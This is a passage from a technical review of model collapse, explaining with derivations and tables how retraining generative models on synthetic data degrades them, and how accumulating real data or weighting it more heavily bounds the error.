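Here $\Sigma_t$ is the variance of the fitted model, and $\lambda$ measures the sampling bias. With $\lambda=1$ there is no bias, and only the randomness of finite samples narrows the distribution. With $\lambda=0.9$, the expected variance falls to 35% of its original value in ten rounds. The randomness of finite samples narrows the distribution far more slowly when the dataset is large. With 10,000 unbiased samples per round, the typical variance of a bell curve falls by about 0.1% in ten rounds.

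A moderate preference for typical output can therefore do more damage in ten rounds than finite samples would do in thousands. Larger datasets don't reduce the damage from this preference, because $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the sample size. The same applies to image models, whose users also often prefer clean, typical pictures to the full variety of the training data.

The disputed plateau, at about twice the first model's error, comes from the synthetic augmentation loop, where error was measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance. To compute this score, an image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numerical features. One bell curve is fitted to the features of the real pictures and another to those of the generated ones, and the score is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two curves.

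Alemohammad and colleagues compared later models with the first one, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked only whether the error would keep rising. A plateau in an experiment can't prove that the error will stay flat, but it doesn't support unlimited growth either. The plateau is still bad for developers, because every later model is worse than the first.

Alemohammad and several co-authors later adopted a middle category, in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024). They call the decline "MADness". In the full form, the distance from the real data grows without limit. In the mitigated form, it settles at a level that is still worse than the first model's:

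$$\mathbb{E}[\text{dist}(G^\infty,p_r)]>\mathbb{E}[\text{dist}(G^1,p_r)].$$

$G^1$ is the first model, $G^\infty$ is the limit of the loop, and $p_r$ is the distribution of real data. They credit Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, with showing that accumulation can reduce the decline without new real data in every round. The two groups now seem to agree on how the curve behaves.

### Fluent answers with wrong facts

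Language researchers have since studied variety and factual accuracy as well as perplexity. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained Gemma 3 1B IT, a one-billion-parameter Google model tuned to follow instructions, for about 15 generations. Each round used 8,000 blocks of 64 tokens from Wikitext-2, and model-written continuations replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the blocks. Training lasted half an epoch per round so that changes would build up gradually.

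The models generated text by sampling each token at random from the 64 most probable tokens (top-k sampling), further restricted to the smallest group of these that held 95% of the probability (top-p sampling). These limits remove unlikely tokens directly. If they removed the full 5% of probability at every step, only about 4% of the 64-token continuations that a model would generate without limits would still be possible. The real loss is smaller wherever the next token is easy to predict, but the method still favours common text.

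Keisha and colleagues tested factual accuracy on five subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 100 questions per subject. They describe three stages, in which the model first answers reliably, then gives well-formed but increasingly wrong answers, and finally answers incoherently, with accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. The second stage began late with 25% synthetic text, midway through the experiment with 50%, and early with 100%. Only the fully synthetic loop reached the third stage.

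One question, based on a passage about Hernán Cortés, was why the Spanish had come to America. The original model gave the correct answer, to expand Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. When half the data was synthetic, the fourth generation answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.93, and later generations kept giving this answer. When a quarter was synthetic, the same error appeared by the sixth generation. Because the passage contained the relevant evidence, the model may have become worse at reading rather than lost a fact.

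In the fully synthetic loop, the models soon lost their fluency. The fifth generation could still write a readable passage about a naval port, although another model, acting as a judge, already gave its exam answers the lowest possible scores. By the eighth generation, the output was repeating a phrase about neighbouring kingdoms, and by the fifteenth it had broken down into fragments. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the vocabulary was, fell to about half its initial level. The stage of fluent but wrong answers was therefore temporary under Replace, and it lasted longer when the training data still contained real text.

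Keisha and colleagues built a second training set from Wikipedia text about religion and tracked accuracy on questions about world religions.

| | General Wikipedia text | Text about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy per generation, percentage points | −0.84 | −0.05 |
| Entropy of the output, first to last | 4.2 to 2.5 | 3.5 to 3.3 |
| Perplexity by the end | about 170 | 35 |

At these rates, accuracy would fall by about 13 points over 15 generations with the general text and by less than one point with the religious text. An entropy of 4.2 corresponds to an even spread over about 67 tokens, and 2.5 to about 12. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about five points, so the individual scores are noisy. Keisha and colleagues also don't make clear how they built the religious dataset. They say they kept the best 100 segments and packed them into 8,000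 blocks, but 100 segments of 64 tokens would fill only about 100 blocks without repetition.

Keisha and colleagues distinguish this decline from catastrophic forgetting, but their experiment doesn't fully support the distinction. Gemma had learned most of the tested facts in its original training, not from the 8,000 Wikipedia blocks, so further training on unrelated text could have overwritten them. The benefit of the religious text fits that explanation. Accuracy fell sooner when the synthetic share was higher, so that share clearly mattered too, but without a run on real text alone we can't say how much of the decline was ordinary forgetting.

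### Facts inside the regenerated text

Shabgahi and colleagues tested models on facts from the training data, which more directly shows what a loop preserves. They trained LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1b, which have about a billion parameters each, in six stages. At every stage, the newest model rewrote all the data from the stage before, and the researchers added a new portion of real text. The first portion was therefore rewritten repeatedly, as in Replace, while the dataset grew and the share of real data fell from 100% to about one-sixth.

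For each paragraph, they wrote five questions with a true and a false continuation, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the true one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and they set 75% as the point of failure. On the first portion, accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second rewriting. The model's answers about a fact could thus become unreliable within two rounds, even though it had trained on the real paragraph at the start and received new real text at every stage.

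The next table gives the results for LLaMA-3.2-1B with the usual loss. The mixed text combined Wikipedia with everyday situations and school mathematics.

| Test | Wikipedia text, first model | After five rounds | Mixed text, first model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 75.1% | 63.3% | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 58.5% | 45.7% | 63.1% | 52.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | not tested | not tested | 8.1% | 5.9% |
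| Facts from the training text | 64.0% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 68.7% |

The models' overall score on facts was higher at the end than at the beginning because each stage added real text containing new facts. This increase hid the rapid loss of facts from the oldest text. Grammar got worse, so the overall result was nearly the opposite of the pattern in which models stay fluent but lose facts. This shows how much that pattern depends on which facts a test covers. Some of the decline in grammar and common sense may also come from training for up to ten epochs per stage on a narrow collection of text.

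Shabgahi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model assigns much higher probabilities to its own output than to unseen text. They attribute the gap partly to greedy sampling, which picks the most probable token. Their remedy, truncated cross-entropy, sets the loss to zero for any token whose predicted probability is above a threshold, usually 0.9, so the model learns only from less predictable tokens.

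A bell curve makes the idea easier to follow. If we train only on samples at least $a$ standard deviations from the mean, the variance of the training data is multiplied by

$$\eta(a)=1+\frac{a\,\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$ and $\Phi$ the probability below it. Leaving out the tenth of the samples closest to the mean gives $\eta\approx1.11$, which just offsets a sampling bias of $\lambda=0.9$. Leaving out more would make the expected variance grow from round to round. In a simulation by Shabgahi and colleagues, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse, while 0.80 could make the variance diverge. The correction therefore has to match the bias fairly closely, and developers who collect text from the web won't know how strong that bias is.

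With truncated cross-entropy, accuracy on the oldest facts reached the failure point after about three rounds, which Shabgahi and colleagues describe as 2.3 times as long as without it. In their abstract, they instead claim that models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data, which is a different quantity, and in their conclusion they give a factor of 1.7. The gains were smaller on standard tests. After five rounds on Wikipedia text, LLaMA scored 71.4% on facts with the new loss and 69.2% without it. On grammar, it scored 63.6% with the new loss and 63.3% without it, but the model with the new loss had started at 76.8%, against 75.1% for the other, so its score fell slightly more.

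Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reported in September on a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* with the same method and the same factor of 2.3 as the 2025 preprint. The preprint is probably an earlier version of that study.

In *SynthSentry*, another preprint from September 2026, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues repeat the claim that fluency is the last quality to decline, and cite measurements in which synthetic text narrows a model's vocabulary. But in their own small fine-tuning test, synthetic text caused no measurable loss of accuracy. That text came from a single round of generation or was written by hand, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on repeated rounds. It does mean that the presence of synthetic text in a training set isn't enough to predict a decline in factual accuracy.

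## Why keeping the original data bounds the error

If every training set still contains the original data, a model can be retrained on its own output indefinitely while its average error stays below a fixed limit. Statisticians have proved this for simple models, even when synthetic data outnumber real data a thousand to one and no new real data are added. The reason is easiest to see in a model that learns a single number.

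### The error of an average

Suppose a population of measurements has an unknown mean $\mu$ and a known variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates $\mu$ by averaging $T$ real measurements, so its expected squared error is $\sigma^2/T$. It then generates synthetic data by drawing $T$ numbers from a distribution with this estimate as its mean and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of these numbers differs from the estimate by a random amount $e_2$, which also has variance $\sigma^2/T$.

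Under Replace, each later round adds an independent error of the same size, as with the mean in the bell-curve example, so the $n$th model's expected squared error is $n\sigma^2/T$.

Under Accumulate, the $n$th model averages $n$ batches. The $n-1$ older batches have the previous estimate $m_{n-1}$ as their average, and the new batch has the average $m_{n-1}+e_n$. So

$$m_n=\frac{(n-1)\,m_{n-1}+(m_{n-1}+e_n)}{n}=m_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}.$$

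The new batch centres on the current estimate, so it doesn't pull the estimate in any particular direction. Only its random error matters, and the older data dilute that error $n$-fold. Variance scales with the square of the weight, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(m_n-\mu)^2]=\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

The sum in brackets is 1.55 for the tenth model and 1.63 for the hundredth, and it never exceeds 1.645. About 61% of that limit comes from the error of the original sample. The real data make up only $1/n$ of the training set for the $n$th model, but they keep their influence because every synthetic batch is centred on an estimate derived from them.

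### Regression, and larger synthetic datasets

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, proved that error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when a chain of linear regressions discards its old data. Linear regression predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues adapted the proof to Accumulate. In their loop, each fitted model relabels the same $T$ inputs, with fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If we leave out the noise that no model could predict, the test errors are

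$$\text{Replace: }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad \text{Accumulate: }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

The first factor is the error of the model trained on real data. It increases with the number of weights to estimate and falls with the number of data points. The second factor is the same as for the average.

Accumulate also gives later models more data, and that alone could explain some of the benefit. Dohmatob and colleagues pointed out an intermediate case to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which the $i$th model trains on $i\times T$ data points that all come from the latest model. Round $i$ then adds error proportional to $1/i$, so the total after $n$ rounds grows roughly as $\ln n$. Xu and colleagues found the same slow growth when the synthetic sample increases linearly. The next table gives the test errors for 1,000 points per batch, 100 inputs and a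 noise variance of one.

| Model in the chain | Replace | Growing dataset, all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10th | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 100th | 11.1 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 1,000th | 111 | 0.83 | 0.18 |

By the tenth model, the larger dataset has removed most of the damage. But the error still grows without limit, and the tenth round requires ten times as much newly generated data as it does under Accumulate.

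Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, note that the models in such regression loops only label data. The loop therefore always has its original inputs. A language model also generates the text itself, so it can lose whole kinds of input.

### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested Accumulate on three kinds of neural network. They trained the language models on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote at a kindergarten reading level. Even the original data were therefore synthetic, but the researchers treated them as the ground truth. In each round, the latest model generated a dataset of the same size, and the researchers trained a newly initialized model under Replace or Accumulate.

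The following table gives the loss per token on held-out stories. The models are small versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 with 9 million to 126 million parameters. Each was trained for one pass through the data, except where the table lists a different number.

| Model | First model | Fourth, Accumulate | Fourth, Replace | Fourth, growing synthetic dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
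| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not tested |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| The same, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not tested |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

In every row, the loss rose under Replace and fell slightly under Accumulate. The sampling method again made a large difference. A temperature below one makes likely tokens even more likely, and at 0.3, shown in the second row, the tenth model under Replace had a loss of 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000. At a temperature of one, the tenth model's perplexity under Replace was about 18.

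The loss under Accumulate may have fallen because later models had more data and so took more training steps, rather than because the synthetic stories taught them anything new. Extra steps would help any model that had not finished learning, and the two rows with a fifth of the stories suggest that these models had not. Three passes over the original stories brought the loss down to 1.99, while one pass over four batches, three of them synthetic, only brought it down to 2.28.

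These runs were also too short to test whether the error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list losses under Accumulate only up to the fourth model and give sample texts only up to the fifth.

For molecules, the model was GeoDiff, a diffusion model that proposes three-dimensional shapes for drug-like molecules, trained on 40,000 examples. Over eight rounds, the loss stayed about level under Accumulate. Under Replace, nearly all the increase in loss came with the first synthetic dataset. That doesn't match the steady growth in the regression formula, so finite samples were probably not the main cause.

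The results for faces were less favourable. A variational autoencoder compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the picture from them. To make a new picture, it decodes a random list. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained such models on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs, and generated 163,000 new faces per round. Under Replace, the models eventually produced a single kind of face. Under Accumulate, the test error rose much more slowly but kept rising. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared.

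The same models could still rebuild a real photograph of someone with glasses or a hat. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that such details came to take up a smaller part of the space of number lists, so random lists rarely produced them. The test error depends largely on how well a model rebuilds real pictures, so it can look acceptable even when the model almost never generates a rare feature.

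### Why the tail can still shrink

Finite samples alone wouldn't make glasses disappear under Accumulate. A model that exactly copies the frequencies in its training data can't lose a case from the original dataset, because the original example is always there. The case can still become rarer. Take an item with one copy in the first batch, and suppose each later batch is the same size. The chance that none of the next nine batches contains it is

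$$e^{-1}\cdot e^{-1/2}\cdot e^{-1/3}\cdots e^{-1/9}\approx 6\%.$$

In those runs, the item's share drops to a tenth of what it was. Under Replace, by comparison, 84% of such items are gone after ten rounds.

A generator that favours typical output causes a different problem, since its errors all point the same way and don't cancel. In the bell-curve loop, let $\lambda$ again be the factor by which sampling narrows the variance in each round. If we ignore random error, the variance under Accumulate follows

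$$v_n=v_{n-1}\left(1-\frac{1-\lambda}{n}\right).$$

With $\lambda=0.9$, the variance falls to 81% of its original value after ten synthetic rounds if the data is kept, compared with 35% under Replace. With the data kept, the variance falls to 66% after 100 rounds and continues towards zero, so this kind of narrowing is much slower but doesn't stop. The $\pi^2/6$ limit assumes that each batch is right on average for the model that generated it, and it doesn't cover a persistent mismatch between synthetic and real data.

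The amount of new data also matters. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss an image study by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. The collapse seemed to occur only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as all the earlier data combined. Random error would then stay small because the batches grow so fast. But two-thirds of every training set would come from the latest model, so a sampling bias of $\lambda=0.9$ would halve the variance in ten rounds.

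### Whether developers can keep everything

The main argument against the early experiments is that nobody deletes the old web when a new model comes out. In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) describe accumulation as the way the internet evolves, with the original data still there but increasingly mixed with model output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call their version pessimistic because it assumes that large amounts of synthetic data reach the web and developers collect all of it without selection.

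Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute, however. Training ten models in sequence means processing 55 batches in total under Accumulate and 10 under Replace. For this reason, Kazdan and colleagues also tested training each model on a fixed-size subsample of the accumulated data. The resulting errors were between those of Replace and Accumulate.

The average of a set of numbers shows why the error falls in between. Suppose the pool keeps growing but each model trains on only $T$ numbers, drawn from it without replacement. Each new batch brings two random errors into the pool, one from choosing the subsample and one from generating the numbers. The pool dilutes both, so its average still settles. The latest model then adds a subsampling error of its own, which nothing dilutes. For large $T$, the expected squared error approaches

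$$\left(\frac{\pi^2}{2}-2\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\approx 2.93\,\frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

With a fixed budget, the error is still bounded, but the limit rises from 1.64 to 2.93 times the first model's error. Rare cases are affected more. The tenth model has only a 10% chance of being trained on any particular real record, and the hundredth has a 1% chance. A record left out of one model's training data stays in the pool, so a later model may be trained on it, but this doesn't help people who use the earlier model.

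Developers who can recognize their original data can train each model on all the real data and only the latest synthetic batch. The error of the average then settles at $\tfrac43\sigma^2/T$, which is lower than under full accumulation, and the dataset never exceeds two batches. Bounding the error therefore doesn't require keeping old synthetic data. The difficulty is telling real data from synthetic data on the web, which Dey and Donoho describe as a daunting challenge.

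The objection to Replace is right that old text stays available, but it is a less reliable guide to what models will train on. Once there is more data than the training budget allows, the outcome depends on which data developers select.

### Which models the limit covers

Dey and Donoho extended the proof of this limit from linear regression to exponential families, a large class of statistical models. In an exponential family, a fixed set of averages contains all the information in the data about the parameters. For example, the share of heads is all we need to estimate a coin's bias. Bell curves also belong to this class, as do Poisson distributions, which describe counts of random events.

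Dey and Donoho's argument relies on large samples. With enough data, many standard estimates behave almost like averages, so they accumulate errors in the same way, with the same factor of $\pi^2/6$. Logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, then behaves like linear regression. The method also covers loops that give some data more weight than other data, and developers could use it to compare such loops by simulation before they pay for any training.

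Barzilai and Shamir point out a gap in this result. It fixes the number of rounds and then lets the samples grow without limit, so it can't tell us how much data a long chain needs. They fill the gap for maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Language models train on essentially this principle. With $T$ samples per round and $d$ parameters, they show that the $n$th model satisfies

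$$\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|\le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{T}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\theta^*$ are the true parameters and $C$ doesn't depend on $n$. The required sample size grows only with powers of $\log n$:

$$T\ge c\,(\log n+1)^2\log^2\!\left(\frac{7dn}{\delta}\right).$$

With 100 parameters and $\delta=0.05$, going from ten rounds to a million raises this requirement by a factor of only about 80.

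The theorem needs several regularity conditions. A small change in the parameters must produce only a small, smooth change in the probabilities, the same outcomes must be possible under every model, and the data must carry information about every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately, and they give reasons for the first two. The third is harder to defend, because many different settings of a large network's weights can produce the same output, and more data can't help distinguish between them.

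They also show that some such conditions are necessary. In one of their counterexamples, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The models can also put some probability between 2 and 3, half of it in a narrow spike. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how much probability goes there, and the spike narrows drastically as $\alpha$ increases.

The true value of $\alpha$ is zero. The first model fits almost perfectly, estimating $\alpha$ at about $1/(2T)$ because the largest of $T$ real numbers falls slightly short of 1. But when it generates $T$ numbers, there is about a one in five chance that at least one lands between 2 and 3. The second model can then place its spike on that number. The spike is so narrow, and its probability density so high, that fitting this one number outweighs a worse fit to all the other data. The second model is then far from the truth even though every real number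 is still in its training set.

This construction depends on the sample size, but a second one works for every sample size. In the second, the number of rounds before collapse can grow as slowly as $\log\log T$. Barzilai and Shamir call both examples artificial and doubt that collapse could happen this way without such abrupt changes. The examples disprove the claim that accumulation always prevents collapse, but they give no reason to expect ordinary language models to fail suddenly.

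Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extend the analysis from a single line of models to a network of models that can learn from one another. They prove that the error stays bounded if every model learns, directly or through other models, from a stable source. This source can be real data or a model that was trained on real data and no longer changes.

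A model can collapse even if it keeps learning from a stable source. In one example, a model learns from both a stable source and a second model that trains only on its own output. The second model's error grows without limit, and the first model takes in a share of that error every round, so both collapse.

Wu and colleagues also use a stricter definition of collapse, which compares a model with one trained on the same amount of real data. Accumulate looks much worse by this standard. Ten batches of real data would reduce the error of the average to a tenth of the first model's error. One real batch and nine synthetic ones leave it at 1.55 times the first model's error, about 15 times the error with ten real batches.

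### One real data point

The most widely reported result in this area is that a single outside data point can prevent collapse. It comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a later version of which appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026 with Di Sarra as a fourth author. The paper studies exponential families in a training loop that discards its old data. Without outside data, maximum likelihood estimation always leads to a model that can produce only a few different outputs. With one outside data point per round, the model can keep its variety, however much synthetic data each round contains.

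The loop receives an outside point in every round, so 1,000 rounds use 1,000 of them. In the long run, the parameters $\theta$ keep fluctuating, and Jangjoo and colleagues derive how often they take each value:

$$p(\theta)\propto e^{-2k\,D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of outside points per round, and $q$ is the distribution they come from. $D_{KL}$ is the model's average extra loss on data from $q$, compared with a perfect model. The number of synthetic points doesn't appear in the formula. We can see why in the case of estimating an average. With $M$ synthetic numbers per round, one real number moves the estimate about $1/M$ of the way back to the truth, while the synthetic numbers add a random error with variance $\sigma^2/M$. A larger $M$ reduces both effects by the same factor.

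The average also shows that the protection is modest. The long-run error is about $\sigma^2/(2k)$, so with one real number per round, the model is about as accurate as an average of two real numbers. A first model trained on 1,000 real numbers would have an error 500 times smaller.

The problem is even worse for rare cases. Suppose a case has a true probability of 1%, and each round contains one real example and a very large number of synthetic ones. According to the formula, the model gives the case a probability below 1 in 10,000 about 85% of the time. With 100 real examples per round, this happens only about 0.02% of the time. For the model to keep a rare case, the outside data have to contain it fairly often.

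King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) claims that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". This is too strong even for exponential families. If a model of a coin receives the same real result, heads, in every round, it will eventually predict only heads. The preprint makes the narrower claim that the outcome depends on the model and the outside data. It also shows that a prior, an initial assumption about the parameters, can prevent collapse without outside data in some models but not others.

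In Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, Roudi said that engineers building the next ChatGPT could already use the findings, but that more work was needed. The evidence beyond exponential families comes from restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple two-layer networks, and King's College London says the group still hopes to test larger networks. Jangjoo and colleagues assume that there is far more data than parameters and that the data can determine those parameters. They acknowledge that large networks operate in a very different regime.

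The long-run balance also develops slowly. It takes on the order of $M$ rounds, or about a trillion rounds with a trillion synthetic data points per round. Over ten rounds, ten real data points among ten trillion synthetic ones would have almost no effect.

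## What a share of synthetic data costs in training

The limits on error under Accumulate assume that synthetic data are right on average for the model that generated them. If the data are systematically wrong, a larger training set can't remove the resulting error as long as the synthetic share stays the same. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues prove this for linear regression in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) and warn that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. How much this matters depends on how wrong the data are. In experiments with language models, some kinds of synthetic text do harm and others speed up learning.

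### A floor under the error

Suppose that real labels follow the rule $x^\top w_R$ and synthetic labels follow $x^\top w_S$, both with random noise, and that the inputs $x$ have the same distribution in both cases. A share $p$ of the training set is synthetic. With unlimited data the noise averages out, and linear regression chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[(x^\top w-x^\top w_R)^2]+p\,\mathbb{E}[(x^\top w-x^\top w_S)^2].$$

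Setting the derivative to zero gives an average of the two rules:

$$w=(1-p)\,w_R+p\,w_S=w_R+p\,(w_S-w_R).$$

The model ends up a fraction $p$ of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one. Its squared error on real data is therefore

$$p^2\,\mathbb{E}[(x^\top w_S-x^\top w_R)^2]=p^2c^2,$$

where $c^2$ is the average squared mismatch between the rules. A model trained on unlimited synthetic data alone would have an error of $c^2$. With 1% synthetic data the floor is one ten-thousandth of that error, with 10% it is a hundredth, and with 50% a quarter.

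A finite training set adds random error. For $n$ examples, $d$ inputs and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, we can arrange the formula in *Strong Model Collapse* as

$$\text{test error}\approx p^2c^2+\left(\sigma^2+p(1-p)c^2\right)\frac{d}{n-d}.$$

The term $p(1-p)c^2$ appears because the model is trained without information about which rule produced each label, so switching between rules acts as extra noise. The next table uses 100 inputs and sets both the noise and the mismatch to one.

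| Training examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic | 50% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.389 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 | 0.0210 | 0.263 |
| 1 million | 0.00010 | 0.00020 | 0.0101 | 0.250 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.0100 | 0.250 |

With 1% synthetic data, the damage is hard to detect until the training set reaches hundreds of thousands of examples. At 100 million examples, the error is about 100 times what it would be with real data alone, though it is still tiny compared with the mismatch. The warning about 1% is correct in the limit, but it doesn't imply a large loss of quality.

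Dohmatob and colleagues call any training data synthetic if its distribution differs from the test data's. Their theorem would therefore apply equally to text that people wrote for some other purpose. It takes the mismatch as given, so it can't be used to estimate how large the mismatch is for a particular model's output.

They also tested the idea on neural networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a larger synthetic share made the error fall more slowly and eventually level off. For language, they trained GPT-2 models on simple children's stories mixed with stories generated by a 124-million-parameter model. With moderate amounts of synthetic text, the loss fell more slowly. The researchers expected the loss to level off, or at least fall much more slowly, with more data, but these runs didn't reach that point.

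Making the model larger didn't solve the problem. In the simplified networks analysed, poor synthetic data harmed larger models more, although the theory predicts that this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Among the GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories, the deeper ones did better with fewer than 10 billion training tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

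### Bounded error that no longer falls

The bound on error under Accumulate applies over many rounds of retraining, while strong model collapse concerns the growth of a single training set, so both can hold in the same loop. In the regression example with 1,000 real points, the error under Accumulate rose from 0.11 to 0.18 and stayed there, neither diverging nor falling over thousands of synthetic batches.

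The results also rest on different assumptions about the mismatch. *Strong Model Collapse* holds $c^2$ fixed while the training set grows. Under Accumulate, the mismatch comes from the random error of a model trained on real data, so it shrinks as that model gets more real data. A regression fitted to $T$ real points has a mismatch of about $\sigma^2d/T$. With 100 inputs and a noise variance of one, this is about 0.1 for 1,000 points and 0.0001 for a million. If half of a later training set comes from this model, the floor falls from about 0.025 to 0.000025. Generating more data from the same model would not change the floor.

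A sampling method that favours typical output causes a mismatch that doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. Better generators then help only until this mismatch dominates.

If new real data keep arriving, the error can fall to zero even though every batch contains some synthetic data. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a share $p$ of each new batch comes from the latest model and the rest is real. The learner can't tell real data from synthetic and averages everything collected so far. We can use the paper's exact formula to calculate the squared error after 1,000 rounds, relative to the error of one real batch.

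| Synthetic share of each new batch | Error after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.008 |
| 75% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.64 |

If the synthetic share $p$ is below 100%, the error keeps falling toward zero because the mismatch shrinks as the models improve. When $p$ is below one half, the error after $t$ rounds is eventually about $1/((1-2p)t)$, which is the usual $1/t$ rate multiplied by $1/(1-2p)$. When $p$ is above one half, the error falls as $t^{-2(1-p)}$, which is extremely slow when $p$ is close to one. Amin and colleagues include the case of exactly one half in the usual $1/t$ rate, but their exact formula has an extra factor of about $\ln t$ in that case.

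Classifiers, which assign each example to a category, can do worse. Suppose an early classifier mislabels some rare kind of example. If more than half of the later labels come from models that repeat the mistake, the wrong label stays in the majority, and a learner that fits the majority never corrects it. Amin and colleagues prove that repeated standard training can stall this way once the synthetic share exceeds one half, even when the task is only to find a threshold on a line. They also construct algorithms that learn the correct rule as long as some of the labels are real, but without considering how much computation these algorithms need.

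### Missing cases and wrong answers

Synthetic data can be correct and still leave things out. An earlier paper, *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), examines how such omissions change a scaling law, the formula that describes how a model's error falls as its training data grow.

Their simplest learner memorizes the answer to every case it has seen and fails on all others. The $i$-th most common case has probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than one, so there is a long tail of rare cases. After $T$ examples, the learner has seen most cases up to a rank of about $T^{1/\beta}$. Its error is the combined probability of the remaining cases, which is proportional to $T^{-(1-1/\beta)}$. With $\beta=1.5$, the exponent is one-third, and a tenfold reduction in error takes 1,000 times as much data.

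If a generator produces only the $k$ most common cases, the error becomes

$$\text{test error}\asymp T^{-(1-1/\beta)}+k^{-(\beta-1)}.$$

The second term is the probability of cases the generator never produces. It dominates once $T$ passes about $k^\beta$, so with $\beta=1.5$ and $k=1{,}000$, the curve flattens at around 32,000 examples. The cut-off may come from the sampling method or from the generator's limited training set. In the latter case, $k$ is about $T_0^{1/\beta}$ for a generator trained on $T_0$ examples. Under Replace, the second term then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

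Real data end this plateau, however small their share. If a fraction $r$ of the examples is real, the plateau lasts until about $k^\beta/r$ examples, or 3.2 million in our case if 1% are real. After that, the error falls as though the model had only the real examples. The synthetic data here contain no mistakes, so they don't contradict the real examples of a rare case. In *Strong Model Collapse*, wrong labels keep arriving in proportion to the real ones, so the model keeps averaging the two. The plateau ends more gradually when the correct answer is uncertain, as with the next word of a text.

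A lower sampling temperature can thin the tail without cutting it off. The synthetic data then has a larger exponent, $\beta'$ instead of $\beta$, and the error falls with the amount of data $T$ as $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta'}$. A temperature of 0.7 turns a $\beta$ of 1.5 into a $\beta'$ of about 2.1, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 19,000 times as much data instead of 1,000 times. *A Tale of Tails* gives the condition for tail narrowing as $\beta' < \beta$, but under its formula learning slows only if $\beta' > \beta$.

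Researchers could see the missing cases in an arithmetic experiment. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare, since the probability of a divisor $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$. With the original data, the model learned new divisors in bursts as training continued. When it trained on another model's output instead, it failed to learn some of those divisors.

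### How much weight real data should get

A developer who knows which data are real can give them more weight. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied loops that keep the original data and add output from only the latest model. With $\lambda$ synthetic examples for every real one, they prove that retraining stays near the best available model if

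$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac12.$$

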